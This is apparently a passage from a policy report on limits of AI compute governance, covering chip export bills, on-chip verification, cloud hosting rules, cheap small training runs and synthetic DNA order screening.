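Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. Mowshowitz lists the bills as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Gomes would build part of the control into the chips, so that they could confirm which computations they had run. He accepts that older chips would lack this function and that it raises civil liberties questions.

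Chip export controls are weakest where a dangerous improvement takes little computing power. A commenter on the AI 2027 post contrasts training runs that cost billions of dollars, which governments could find, with a $4,500 round of extra training that made a small open model competitive with frontier models in high-school mathematics. Export controls could not prevent such a small training run.

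Rules for hosting companies could reach widely because few countries have the necessary data centres. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in 39 countries, only 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with such chips, and all other countries together had 52. The two governments could therefore regulate almost half of these regions, and probably more than half of the computing power.

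A company that runs a model for its customers can read their requests, but one that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has installed. Hosting rules also don't cover private servers. The rules will cover less AI use as strong models become small enough to run on ordinary computers. In Epoch AI's 2025 study, this took less than a year.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA stays useful as open models spread, but only if every important supplier takes part, because a refused customer can try a company in a country that doesn't require screening. Even then, some laboratories can avoid screening by making short pieces of DNA themselves. Screening also can't prevent hacking or fraud, which need no physical materials.
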